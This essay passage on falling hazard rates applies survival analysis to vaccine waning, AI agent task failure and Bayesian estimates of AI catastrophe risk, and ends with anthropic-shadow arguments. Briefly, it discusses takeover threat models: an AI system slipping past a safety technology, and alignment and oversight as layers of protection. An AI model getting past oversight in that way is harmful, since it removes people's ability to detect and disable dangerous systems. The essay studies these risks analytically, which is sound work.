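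Selection can also cause a real effect through employers. They cannot observe an applicant's productivity, so they may reason that someone still unemployed after eight months has probably been turned down by others for good reason. A long gap then hurts the applicant's chances because employers know about selection among the unemployed. Results from different cities support this reading. Callbacks fell more steeply with the length of unemployment where jobs were plentiful, and a long gap is stronger evidence against an applicant there because good candidates should have found work. Kroft and colleagues argue that a simple loss of skills could not readily explain that pattern. They also question the standard practice of trying to split duration effects cleanly into a selection part and a real part, since here selection produces the real effect.

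### What observed differences can identify

Economists usually cannot assign durations at random, so they have worked out what ordinary data can establish. One source of information is a known difference between groups. Suppose members of group B have exactly twice the hazard of comparable members of group A, and group A's hazard starts at 5 percent and falls as in the two factories.

| Years | Group A | Group B, if every member's hazard really falls | Group B, if the fall is selection |
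|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If each member's hazard really falls, group B's hazard stays at twice group A's. If selection causes the fall, that ratio shrinks toward one, because group B loses its frail members faster. Group A's data alone fit both explanations, but comparing the two groups distinguishes them.

In 1982 the economists Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder proved a general version. They assumed that each person's hazard is the product of an unobserved frailty, a factor for observed characteristics, and a pattern over time that everyone shares. If frailty has a finite average and the same distribution in every group, and the observed characteristics affect the hazard, then unlimited data determine both the shared time pattern and the spread of frailty. James Heckman and Burton Singer (1984) showed that a condition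 on how quickly extreme frailties become rarer could replace the assumption of a finite average.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the factor for group B shrinks from two towards one over time, the gap closes without any selection. According to Kroft and colleagues, Heckman and Singer also showed that researchers with data on only one spell per person cannot separate the two explanations unless they assume something about the form of the hazard. Researchers can separate them using repeated spells, as Proschan did, but they must then make strong assumptions about how one person's hazard changes from spell to spell. For example, a worker's second spell may be longer because the worker lost skills during the first.

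### Vaccines that seem to wear off

A vaccine trial randomly assigns people to two groups with different hazards. Researchers usually measure a vaccine's efficacy as one minus the ratio of the vaccinated group's hazard to the control group's. The vaccine appears to be wearing off if this ratio rises towards one, but the table above shows the same convergence with no change in anyone's hazard. The most exposed people in the control group catch the disease early, while equally exposed vaccinated people stay uninfected for longer. After some time, the uninfected people left in the control group are less exposed on average than those left in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine looks weaker than it is.

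*Efficacy of RTS,S malaria vaccines* (Bejon, White and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in early trials of the vaccine, which had 4,453 participants at 11 African sites. For 1,376 of them, regular blood tests detected infections whether or not the person felt ill. Just after vaccination, the vaccinated group's hazard of infection was about half the control group's. In the unadjusted data, that ratio then grew thirteenfold per year, fast enough to wipe out the protection in less than four months.

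The team then allowed for local malaria prevalence and for unobserved differences in exposure, which they modelled with a gamma-distributed frailty. The estimated yearly multiplier for the ratio dropped from 13.1 to 0.83, so there was no longer any sign of waning. The analysis could not rule out waning, because the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 8.1 and the adjustment relied on assumed shapes for both the frailty and the hazard.

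The same adjustment made hardly any difference for malaria with fever. Efficacy fell from 36 percent at vaccination to nothing after three years, and the adjustment moved the yearly multiplier only from 1.14 to 1.13. Bejon and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of the length of follow-up. Testing for infection covered a single malaria season, in which about 60 percent of participants had an episode, and the rest probably included people who had hardly been exposed. The data on illness covered up to four years, over which a person's exposure could change, so a fixed group of unexposed people was less likely to build up.

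Even the fall in protection against illness may not mean that the vaccine wore off. Unvaccinated children catch malaria more often and may develop natural immunity sooner, which would bring their risk of illness closer to that of vaccinated children. That would be a real change in hazard in the control group, but the trial data could not distinguish it from a loss of the vaccine's own effect.

The effect of selection can vary widely between datasets. Nikas, Ahmed and Zarnitsyna (2023), in *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation*, used simulations to show that differences in susceptibility and in response to a vaccine can change its measured effectiveness even when nobody's immunity is fading. For Hong Kong's 2012/2013 influenza season, however, *Waning in influenza vaccine effectiveness against influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-associated hospitalization in children* estimates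 that selection exaggerated the loss of effectiveness by only 5.9 percentage points over about eight months, and concludes that it is unlikely to account for the waning that researchers had observed.

A change in study design can reduce the problem before any modelling. Lipsitch, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) describe one such design in *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies*. It leaves out unvaccinated people, the group that loses its most susceptible members fastest, and compares infections on each day of the season between people vaccinated early and people vaccinated late. If protection wanes, the early group should have a higher infection rate. Some selection can remain if the virus is spreading before the late group is vaccinated, because that group's most susceptible members may catch the disease before they get the vaccine.

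### Do AI agents become more reliable as a task goes on?

The same question is open for AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Here the hazard is the rate of failure per minute of human working time. The data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks of different lengths and records how often they succeed. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton with changing his mind about whether the hazard is constant.

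Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}.$$

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and τ sets the overall time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. For every AI model in the data, k was significantly below 1. Most values were close to 0.6, at which the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. For humans k was about 0.37, so the hazard falls more steeply. The table compares three performers that each succeed on half of all tasks of a given length.

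| Task length, relative to the length with 50% success | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The hazard might really fall as an agent works through a task. An agent that has got through the first hour may have understood the problem and set up the tools it needs, so its next step is less likely to fail. Alternatively, tasks might differ in difficulty per minute, and the successes on long tasks might come mostly from the easier ones. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He made a similar point about the human curve, which combines people of different ability.

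Hamilton's curve fits both explanations, because every Weibull curve with k below 1 satisfies Bernstein's condition and is therefore also a mixture of constant hazards. Comparing AI models does not help much either. Ord reports that k has hardly changed as models improved, and that almost all the progress came through the time scale, τ. Both explanations predict this, because if a new model halves the hazard at every point of every task, τ gets longer and k stays the same, whether the original fall was real or came from mixing. The comparison of groups fails here because the mixture that gives an exact Weibull curve has an infinite average hazard, and Elbers and Ridder's theorem requires a finite one.

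The shape of the curve is uncertain. The log-logistic distribution fits slightly better than the Weibull, and their estimates of how short a task must be for an agent to succeed 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Researchers could start by running one agent many times on each task to estimate a separate success rate for every task. If tasks of the same length had nearly equal success rates, differences in difficulty among them could not be producing the fall. If the rates varied widely, researchers could calculate how much of a fall that variation would produce on its own and compare it with k = 0.6. They would also need to check whether long tasks differ in kind from short ones, since METR's original 170 tasks came from three benchmarks that covered different ranges of length.

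Success rates still don't show when in a task the agent goes wrong. Researchers could record the first error from which a run never recovers and check whether such errors become rarer as the task goes on. But the steps of a real task differ, and errors may become rarer only because the last steps are easy. A cleaner experiment would build long tasks out of independent short ones and shuffle their order, so that each short task appears equally often at the beginning and at the end.

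Shuffling leaves one source of selection, because only runs that got through the first nine pieces reach the tenth, and in those runs the agent may have happened to choose a good approach. Researchers could remove it as Kroft and colleagues did with their résumés, by assigning the position instead of letting the agent reach it. They would give the agent correct work for the first nine pieces and ask it to continue. If it then did no better on a piece in tenth place than in first, that would mean progress through the task doesn't make an agent more reliable, and mixed difficulty would become the more likely explanation of Hamilton's result.

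## What does the falling hazard mean when there is only one world?

People will go through the development of AI only once, so after twenty years without a catastrophe they will have the record of one surviving civilisation. They can't repeat the process, as engineers can when they put a repaired machine back into service to see how long it lasts the second time, or randomise it, as economists can with spells of unemployment. The falling hazard is therefore an average over the possible worlds, weighted by how likely people believe each one to be.

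### Evidence of safety and causes of safety

Ord distinguishes two ways something can come to look more robust as it ages. In a causal increase, the thing itself becomes sturdier. The essayist Nassim Taleb, who developed the idea of the Lindy effect, had this kind in mind when he described things that grow stronger under shocks and stresses. In an evidential increase, the thing doesn't change, but an observer learns that it was probably sturdy all along.

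If something made a civilisation more robust, its hazard would really fall. In the two-world example, the estimated hazard falls only because we gain evidence about it.

Ord also discusses a mechanism between the two, suggested by Taleb, in which a thing's robustness changes at random and the thing fails if its robustness ever drops below some minimum. Things that have lasted a long time are then likely to be more robust than when they started. Their hazard has really changed, but by chance rather than because they survived. The same could happen to a civilisation whose safety arrangements drifted with politics, and further drift could raise its hazard again.

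Years without a disaster can even make the world more dangerous. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody moves to ban stronger systems, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. An observer in the 2030s would have lowered their estimate of the hazard while the lack of a disaster was helping to raise the actual hazard. The philosophers admit that the size of this effect is hard to estimate, and they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

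Ord also distinguishes between an empirical and an epistemic form of the Lindy effect. The empirical form appears in recorded lifespans, so researchers can test for it by collecting more of them. The epistemic form concerns what a rational person should expect, given what they know. Experiments cannot really refute it, and Ord thinks it more useful to ask which priors, models and evidence produce it. The two forms coincide for anyone who knows the true distribution of lifespans. Proschan's aircraft showed the empirical form. AI catastrophe has only the epistemic form, so a chart of its falling hazard shows somebody's beliefs, and two people can draw different charts from the same history without either of them misreading it.

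### A correct forecast that fits neither world

After 20 quiet years in the two-world example, the estimate is 1.30 percent a year. The actual hazard is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so the estimate is wrong whichever world is real, though it can still be the right forecast.

To see why, imagine 10,000 civilisations, half in each kind of world. After 20 years, about 4,901 of the safer ones and 677 of the dangerous ones survive. In the following year, about 69 of these 5,578 survivors suffer a catastrophe, or 1.2 percent, which is slightly below 1.30 percent because the average hazard keeps falling during the year. An assessor who still used the original 5.05 percent would have predicted about 275 catastrophes, roughly four times the actual number.

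The other 9,999 civilisations are imaginary, and their proportions only represent a person's degrees of belief. If the even split was a poor starting point, the forecast of 1.30 percent is poor too, however carefully the person calculated it.

A forecast can also be right on average but of little use in a particular case. Ord's example is the rule that a thing will last as long again as it has lasted so far. The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived this rule from the idea that we probably observe things at an ordinary moment in their lifespans. If we apply it to every person in every year of their life, half the estimates will be too high and half too low. But the estimate for a ten-year-old is ten more years, and for a ninety-year-old it is ninety more. Life tables give far better estimates because they use what we know about human ageing. Similarly, direct evidence about which world we are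 in, such as a reliable test of what an AI system is aiming at, would be more useful than the average over both worlds.

A person with the two-world prior can also calculate at the outset that the hazard for survivors will fall to 1.30 percent in year 20 and 0.58 percent in year 30. The initial forecast of a 51 percent chance of surviving 30 years already includes those lower figures. Ord points to the same mathematics in economics, where Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about a constant discount rate makes the effective rate decline for more distant years. Averaging over the possible rates produces that decline, with no need for new evidence. A government therefore gains no safety by waiting for the estimated hazard to fall, because waiting does not change its chance of avoiding catastrophe until then.

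### Should a rational person expect to change their mind?

The fall might seem to break a rule of rational belief. If someone knows today that their estimate will be 2.78 percent in ten years, they should apparently adopt 2.78 percent now.

But they know it only on the condition that no catastrophe happens, and the two possible outcomes pull their beliefs in opposite directions.

| After ten years | Chance of this outcome | Probability of the dangerous world | Average of the world hazards |
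|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 68% | 27% | 2.78% |
| Catastrophe | 32% | 98% | 9.85% |
| Weighted average | | 50% | 5.05% |

The averages in the last row equal the figures the person started with, as Bayes' rule requires. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. But a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Someone who holds one of a hundred raffle tickets should be 99 percent sure that their credence in winning will fall to zero at the draw. Until then it should stay at 1 percent, because there is a 1 percent chance that it will rise to certainty. Survival is similar, with a likely small revision in one direction and a less likely large one in the other.

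(After an extinction nobody would be left to make the upward revision. Philosophers dispute whether that prevents survivors from making the downward one.)

The balance also limits how far evidence can raise a person's credence. Evidence that has probability q can multiply their credence in anything by at most 1/q, since a larger increase would push their expected future credence above their present one. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent should therefore see at most a 10 percent chance that their estimate will ever reach 10 percent. If they expect to be far more worried once they see the AI systems of the 2030s, their present estimate is too low.

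The same limit applies to reassurance, so survival is strong evidence of safety only for people who seriously doubted that it would happen. In the two-world example, survival had a probability of 68 percent, so it could multiply the credence in the safer world by at most 1/0.68, or 1.47. It raised that credence from 50 to 73 percent, a factor of 1.46. A person who was 95 percent sure of surviving the decade can raise their credence in any safe world by a factor of only about 1.05.

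The estimated hazard can also rise predictably. A patient may have a risky operation next month that the hospital could still cancel. The patient's chance of dying in surgery rises as the date approaches without a cancellation, and falls only once the operation is under way and going well. Someone who thinks the danger lies in AI systems that nobody has built yet can likewise reasonably expect to become more worried as such systems get closer, and less worried only after living alongside them for a while.

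### How far the fall depends on the prior

The next table compares three gamma priors that have the same mean, 5 percent a year, and differ only in their spread, σ².

| σ² | Prior probability of a hazard below 1% a year | Chance of 20 quiet years | Hazard after 20 quiet years | Chance of surviving the next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 41% | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1 | 18% | 50% | 2.5% | 67% |
| 4 | 52% | 67% | 1.0% | 86% |

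At the start, all three people would have put the hazard at 5 percent a year. Twenty years later, one of them gives slightly worse than even odds of surviving the next two decades, and another is fairly confident of surviving them. The confident one had thought from the start that the hazard was more likely than not to be under 1 percent, and had averaged 5 percent only because of a small chance that it was very high.

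An engineer can estimate the spread in a fleet of machines from the records of many failures. A civilisation has only one run without a failure to go on, which hardly helps to choose between these priors. Twenty years without a catastrophe are only 1.6 times as likely under the widest prior as under the narrowest. Ord makes a related point that millions of recorded deaths have fixed our beliefs about human mortality so firmly that one more person's survival barely affects them. We have no such records for civilisations that develop AI, so the estimate has to rely on the prior instead.

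Very different priors can produce the same estimate of risk. In September 2026, TechSpot (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10 percent. A figure of exactly 10 percent could come from a known hazard of 1.05 percent a year, in which case the chance for the next decade would still be 10 percent after ten years of survival. It could also come from a one-in-ten chance of a world with a hazard of 50 percent a year and a nine-in-ten chance of a world with no hazard. Ten quiet years would then nearly rule out the dangerous world, and the chance for the next decade would be about 0.07 percent. Hubinger's own view seems to fit neither case. He said that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about a superintelligence that might arise when AI systems improve themselves.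 Years without such systems would be only weak evidence against that view.

The problem remains even if we claim to know nothing. Ord describes a "vague prior" of Gott's that treats every order of magnitude for a thing's lifespan as equally likely. Gott combines it with the assumption that we observe the thing at a random moment of its existence, which gives a current hazard of 1/t for something that has lasted t years. Applied to AI, this is 1.4 percent a year if the clock started with the founding of the field in 1956, and about 25 percent if it started with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Ord says the argument seems to produce the effect from nothing, and warns that it depends on knowing exactly nothing. We do know something about AI, including that the systems of 1956 could not have taken over the world.

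### What might make a world safe?

So far we have described the safer world only with a number. Cappelen and his co-authors describe what could make our world the safer one. They consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. In their model, humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail, and each layer corresponds to a "survival story".

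| Survival story | Why people survive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody finds out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity | Progress has been fast and well funded, and millions of AIs of merely human ability might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such systems | Each developer gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that leave people alive | Competition for resources, and human plans to control AI, create conflict |
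| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks build up over time, and new abilities can outrun old safety methods |

Decades in which nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI support the first of the four stories, but they provide almost no evidence about the last two, which we can test only by living alongside such systems for years. An assessor's estimate of the hazard could therefore fall for a long time because a plateau looked more and more likely, then jump back up when the plateau ended.

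Cappelen and colleagues calculate the overall probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four layers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each layer 10 percent gets 66 percent, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 percent gets 0.01 percent, which is 6,561 times lower. They reject the strong optimist's figures as inappropriate and argue that the risk is at least 5 percent. They point out that even someone who is 80 percent sure of a plateau must be at least 75 percent sure of alignment or oversight to get below 5 percent.

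An assessor who takes the pessimist and the strong optimist equally seriously can combine their views in several ways, and the results differ widely.

One way to combine the two views is to treat them as two possible worlds, each with a probability of one half. The chance of destruction is then the ordinary average of the chances in those worlds, 33 percent.

A second way is to build synthetic forecasts by drawing the figure for each layer at random from one forecaster or the other. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used this technique in 2018 on the question of why nobody has detected alien civilisations. Here the synthetic forecasts average 6.25 percent, but most are far lower and a few are far higher. Eleven in sixteen are below 1 percent, because two optimistic draws are enough to make the product that small even if the other draws are pessimistic. One in sixteen is 66 percent.

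The synthetic method assumes that a forecaster's view of one layer is unrelated to their view of the next. That is doubtful, since people who are hopeful about alignment are often hopeful about oversight for the same reasons. If forecasters disagree because they hold two different pictures of the world, then finding that the first layer had failed should make the pessimist's picture more credible. The chance that the second layer also fails would rise from 50 to 82 percent. When the calculation includes this correlation, the answer returns to 33 percent.

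A third way is to take the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds, which gives 1.4 percent. This can make sense when several people have made noisy estimates of one quantity and their errors are as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. It gives the wrong answer when the figures belong to rival worlds, only one of which is real. Suppose four coins are either all weighted like the optimist's layers or all weighted like the pessimist's, with equal probability, and a ticket pays 100 dollars if all four land on "fail". The ticket is worth about 33 dollars on average, so anyone who sold it for 1.40 dollars would lose more than 30 dollars on average. The aggregate hazard is also an average over rival worlds, so its formula uses the arithmetic mean.

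Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, also objects to treating the layers too simply. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the layers make the probability of destruction higher than it first appears. He adds that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate: option uncertainty, which is roughly doubt about what the available choices would lead to, and state-space uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete. State-space uncertainty matters for any mixture of worlds because survival can move probability only between worlds the assessor has thought of. A danger missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, however long the record.

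### Are such probabilities good enough to act on?

Any prior over these worlds is a personal judgement. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it reflects the person's views on matters such as timelines, the difficulty of alignment and the quality of governance. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a large survey of AI researchers. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely moved but their uncertainty widened, mostly towards higher risk. Because language models learn from what people have written, their 10 percent estimate is not much of an independent check on human opinion.

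The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted model, as astronomers can for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts depends on size, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

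They cite as evidence a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the forecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

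A good record on other questions would not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. This is a problem for anyone relying on a falling hazard, because after a long quiet period the estimates are too small to check against a track record.

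Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI and reached a similarly critical verdict. According to Human-IST's summary of the review, also titled *AI going rogue?* (2026), the 81 peer-reviewed papers contain many bold but unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

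If the tournament's figures are roughly right, the falling hazard hardly matters. Suppose someone spreads the risk evenly over the years to 2100 and gives equal weight to three worlds, based on the experts' upper-quartile, median and lower-quartile estimates of 12, 3 and 0.25 percent. The aggregate hazard starts at 0.069 percent a year and falls to 0.068 percent after 20 years without a catastrophe. This person expected to survive in any of the three worlds, so they learn almost nothing from surviving. The hazard falls a lot only for people who began with a substantial belief that it was high, and Narayanan and Kapoor find those beliefs the least justified.

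Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez finds a similar weakness through modelling. He estimates the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, from any cause, using three kinds of hazard. The first includes a temporary time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves at random through a series of phases, with several competing causes of collapse. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop. He fits the models to the extinction forecasts from the same tournament. The median estimates range from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, and almost all of the spread comes from the choice of model. When he allows for doubt about how forecasts of extinction relate to collapse, the data barely shift the prior. The lowest estimate is labelled "post-alignment", so part of the gap probably reflects whether a model assumes that the hardest problem has already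 been solved. Even so, his work shows that using a prior over constant hazards is a strong assumption, whatever numbers are chosen, because it excludes every world in which the danger rises or passes.

One reply to the sceptics is that people have to act under uncertainty anyway. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues from decision theory that rational people should represent such uncertainty with probabilities. It adds that a possible flaw in the argument for AI risk reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, in principle, giving probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments imposing burdens on people based on numbers that nobody can justify to them.

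Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because unreliable probabilities weaken the case for burdensome restrictions and equally weaken any claim that twenty years without a catastrophe have shown restrictions to be unnecessary.

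Another reader argued that estimates of AI risk are hard to interpret because they have no baseline that excludes precautions. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. AI risk comes entirely from human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product that works, so the hazard of a world depends on what its people do about the danger. Two assessors who both say "5 percent a year" may disagree about whether that figure already includes the precautions they are arguing over.

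## Can survivors count their own survival as evidence?

The estimates in the previous sections fell because people treated survival as evidence. Some scientists and philosophers object that survivors should not do this when the catastrophe would have killed everyone. Nobody remains to observe an extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the world is. On this view, survival is not evidence about how dangerous the world is, because any observers were bound to find that humanity had survived.

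In the two-world example, 30 years of survival lowered the probability of the dangerous world from 50 to 4.9 percent and the aggregate hazard from 5.05 to 0.58 percent a year. If survival does not count as evidence, neither figure changes. People who accept this objection would then estimate the next year's hazard to be nearly nine times as high as people who reject it would.

### The anthropic shadow

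The best-known source of the objection is *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), a paper about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these happen partly from craters, ash and other traces. But if a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to study the traces. *Anthropic Shadow* argues that the record therefore leaves out the worst disasters and leads scientists to underestimate the risk.

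Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period. It happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. For people who know only that they exist, the probability that it happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 percent, while the true chance was 5.5 times as high. That ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

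Ćirković and colleagues criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could reach, without setting off a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival does not show that colliders are safe, because if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be here to observe it. They prefer evidence that does not depend on the Earth having survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, for example, reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that the disasters are rare.

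The paper is mainly about natural risks, although it lists AI among the man-made ones. The objection also applies readily to AI, because Q is zero for extinction by AI.

### Why long survival still counts

In the philosopher John Leslie's classic reply, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, since his survival would then be far less surprising. He has this reason even though he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him.

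*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns a similar case into a decision. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about 0.1 percent, because switching guarantees one turn with the dangerous gun. Yet someone who thinks survival is uninformative would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second round.

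The prisoner and the player were both alive before the shooting started, so they could have worked out their chances in advance. So could people alive at the start of AI development. Nobody was around to make forecasts at the start of the Earth's geological record, which may be why the objection seems more natural there.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives a more general reply. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself whether they could have had different evidence. He considers someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally, her catch is not evidence about whether the pond has small fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she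 could not have caught one in either case.

He then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the Earth's history and finds no fatal eruption. She can clearly treat this as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, since she could have found one. Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth. The only relevant difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, which is equally likely at any eruption rate. Thomas concludes that they should give the same estimate of the eruption rate.

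He also explains what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. Suppose the Earth has had one eruption in 11 periods, each eruption had a 90 percent chance of ending life, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Which chance of an eruption it favours |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
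| Both together | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Where life survives, even planets with frequent eruptions will usually show few of them, so a quiet record is a poor guide to the true rate. But life is much less likely to survive on planets with frequent eruptions. Survival and the quiet record together favour the rate that matches the record, one eruption in 11 periods. Thomas says the case for the shadow leaves out the first row.

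A commenter on *Against Anthropic Shadow* defended the objection by contrasting a bird's-eye view of every planet with a worm's-eye view of only the planets with living observers. The commenter argued that we have only the worm's-eye view, so our calculations should take the existence of observers for granted. The commenter later disowned this argument. It would require us to ignore the first row of the table, although we know that life survived.

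### Who counts as an observer?

Philosophers have proposed rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and two are especially common. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from your reference class, the group of observers you might have been. Under the self-indication assumption, you give each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains.

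*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both the self-sampling and self-indication rules to the Cold War. In its example, a cold war causes extinction with a probability of 99 percent in one kind of world and 10 percent in the other. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. The two rules give different starting odds, because self-indication already favours the less dangerous worlds, which contain more people on average. But for somebody living after the war, both give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low. Under the anthropic shadow argument, the odds would stay at 1 to 1.

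The two rules agree here because every history in which humanity survives has the same total population. The totals differ in the two-world example, where the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years in the safer world and 10 years in the dangerous one. The safer world therefore has many more people still to come. Under self-sampling, those future people make the safer world less likely, since a person picked at random from a long history would probably not live so near its beginning. This is the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think.

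The next table shows how much the reference class matters. It assumes that the population stays constant until a catastrophe kills everyone, and that all earlier generations together count as much as 1,000 years of the present population. The first three rows also assume only one civilisation.

| Rule | Reference class | Probability of the dangerous world after 30 quiet years | Aggregate hazard per year |
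|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Makes no difference | 4.9% | 0.58% |
| Self-sampling | Everyone who ever lives | 8% | 0.9% |
| Self-sampling | Everyone who lives after AI development begins | 31% | 3.1% |
| Self-sampling, with a vast number of civilisations | Only people living 30 years after AI development begins | 50% | 5.05% |

In the second and third rows, survival still counts as evidence. The Doomsday Argument raises the starting probability to 62 percent in the second row, and in the third row it raises the probability after the first year to 97 percent. In both rows, the probability then falls as the years pass. The objection succeeds only in the last row. With enough civilisations, some will last 30 years even if all of them are in dangerous worlds, so people will exist at that point in history in either case. If they compare themselves only with one another, they learn nothing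 from having survived.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that this reference class is arbitrary. It contains only observers at the same point in history as us, and nobody has a clear way to define what counts as the same point for a civilisation on another planet. The post also cites an earlier book in which Bostrom proposed that conclusions of this kind deserve respect only if they do not depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Bostrom used this test to reject the Doomsday Argument, and the anthropic shadow seems to fail it too.

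*Doomsday and objective chance* (Thomas 2021) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's principle that people should usually match their degrees of belief to the chances they know. If the dangerous world gives humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving 30 years, someone who supposes we live in that world should be 5 percent confident of surviving, however many people depend on the outcome. The Doomsday Argument then loses its force, and the ordinary calculation gives 4.9 percent. Thomas expects this step to be controversial, because other theories apply the principle to someone who does not yet know who they are. But those theories do not generally support the anthropic shadow, and ordinary reasoning about chances would be very awkward if we had to consider how many people every coin toss might affect.

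### How humanity's survival limits natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used survival as evidence on a much longer timescale. They assumed a constant rate of natural extinction and asked which rates fit the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would make surviving that long a million times less likely than a very low rate would, so they treated anything higher as almost impossible. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would make it ten times less likely, which gives a tighter but less certain limit. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the tighter limit to 1 in 870,000.

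They then tested whether the anthropic shadow could have misled them. Perhaps early humans had to develop language, writing or science before anyone could examine the record, so that observers would always find a long past behind them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this step in four ways:

- as a single chance event with a constant rate
- as an event that becomes more likely over time
- as a series of chance events
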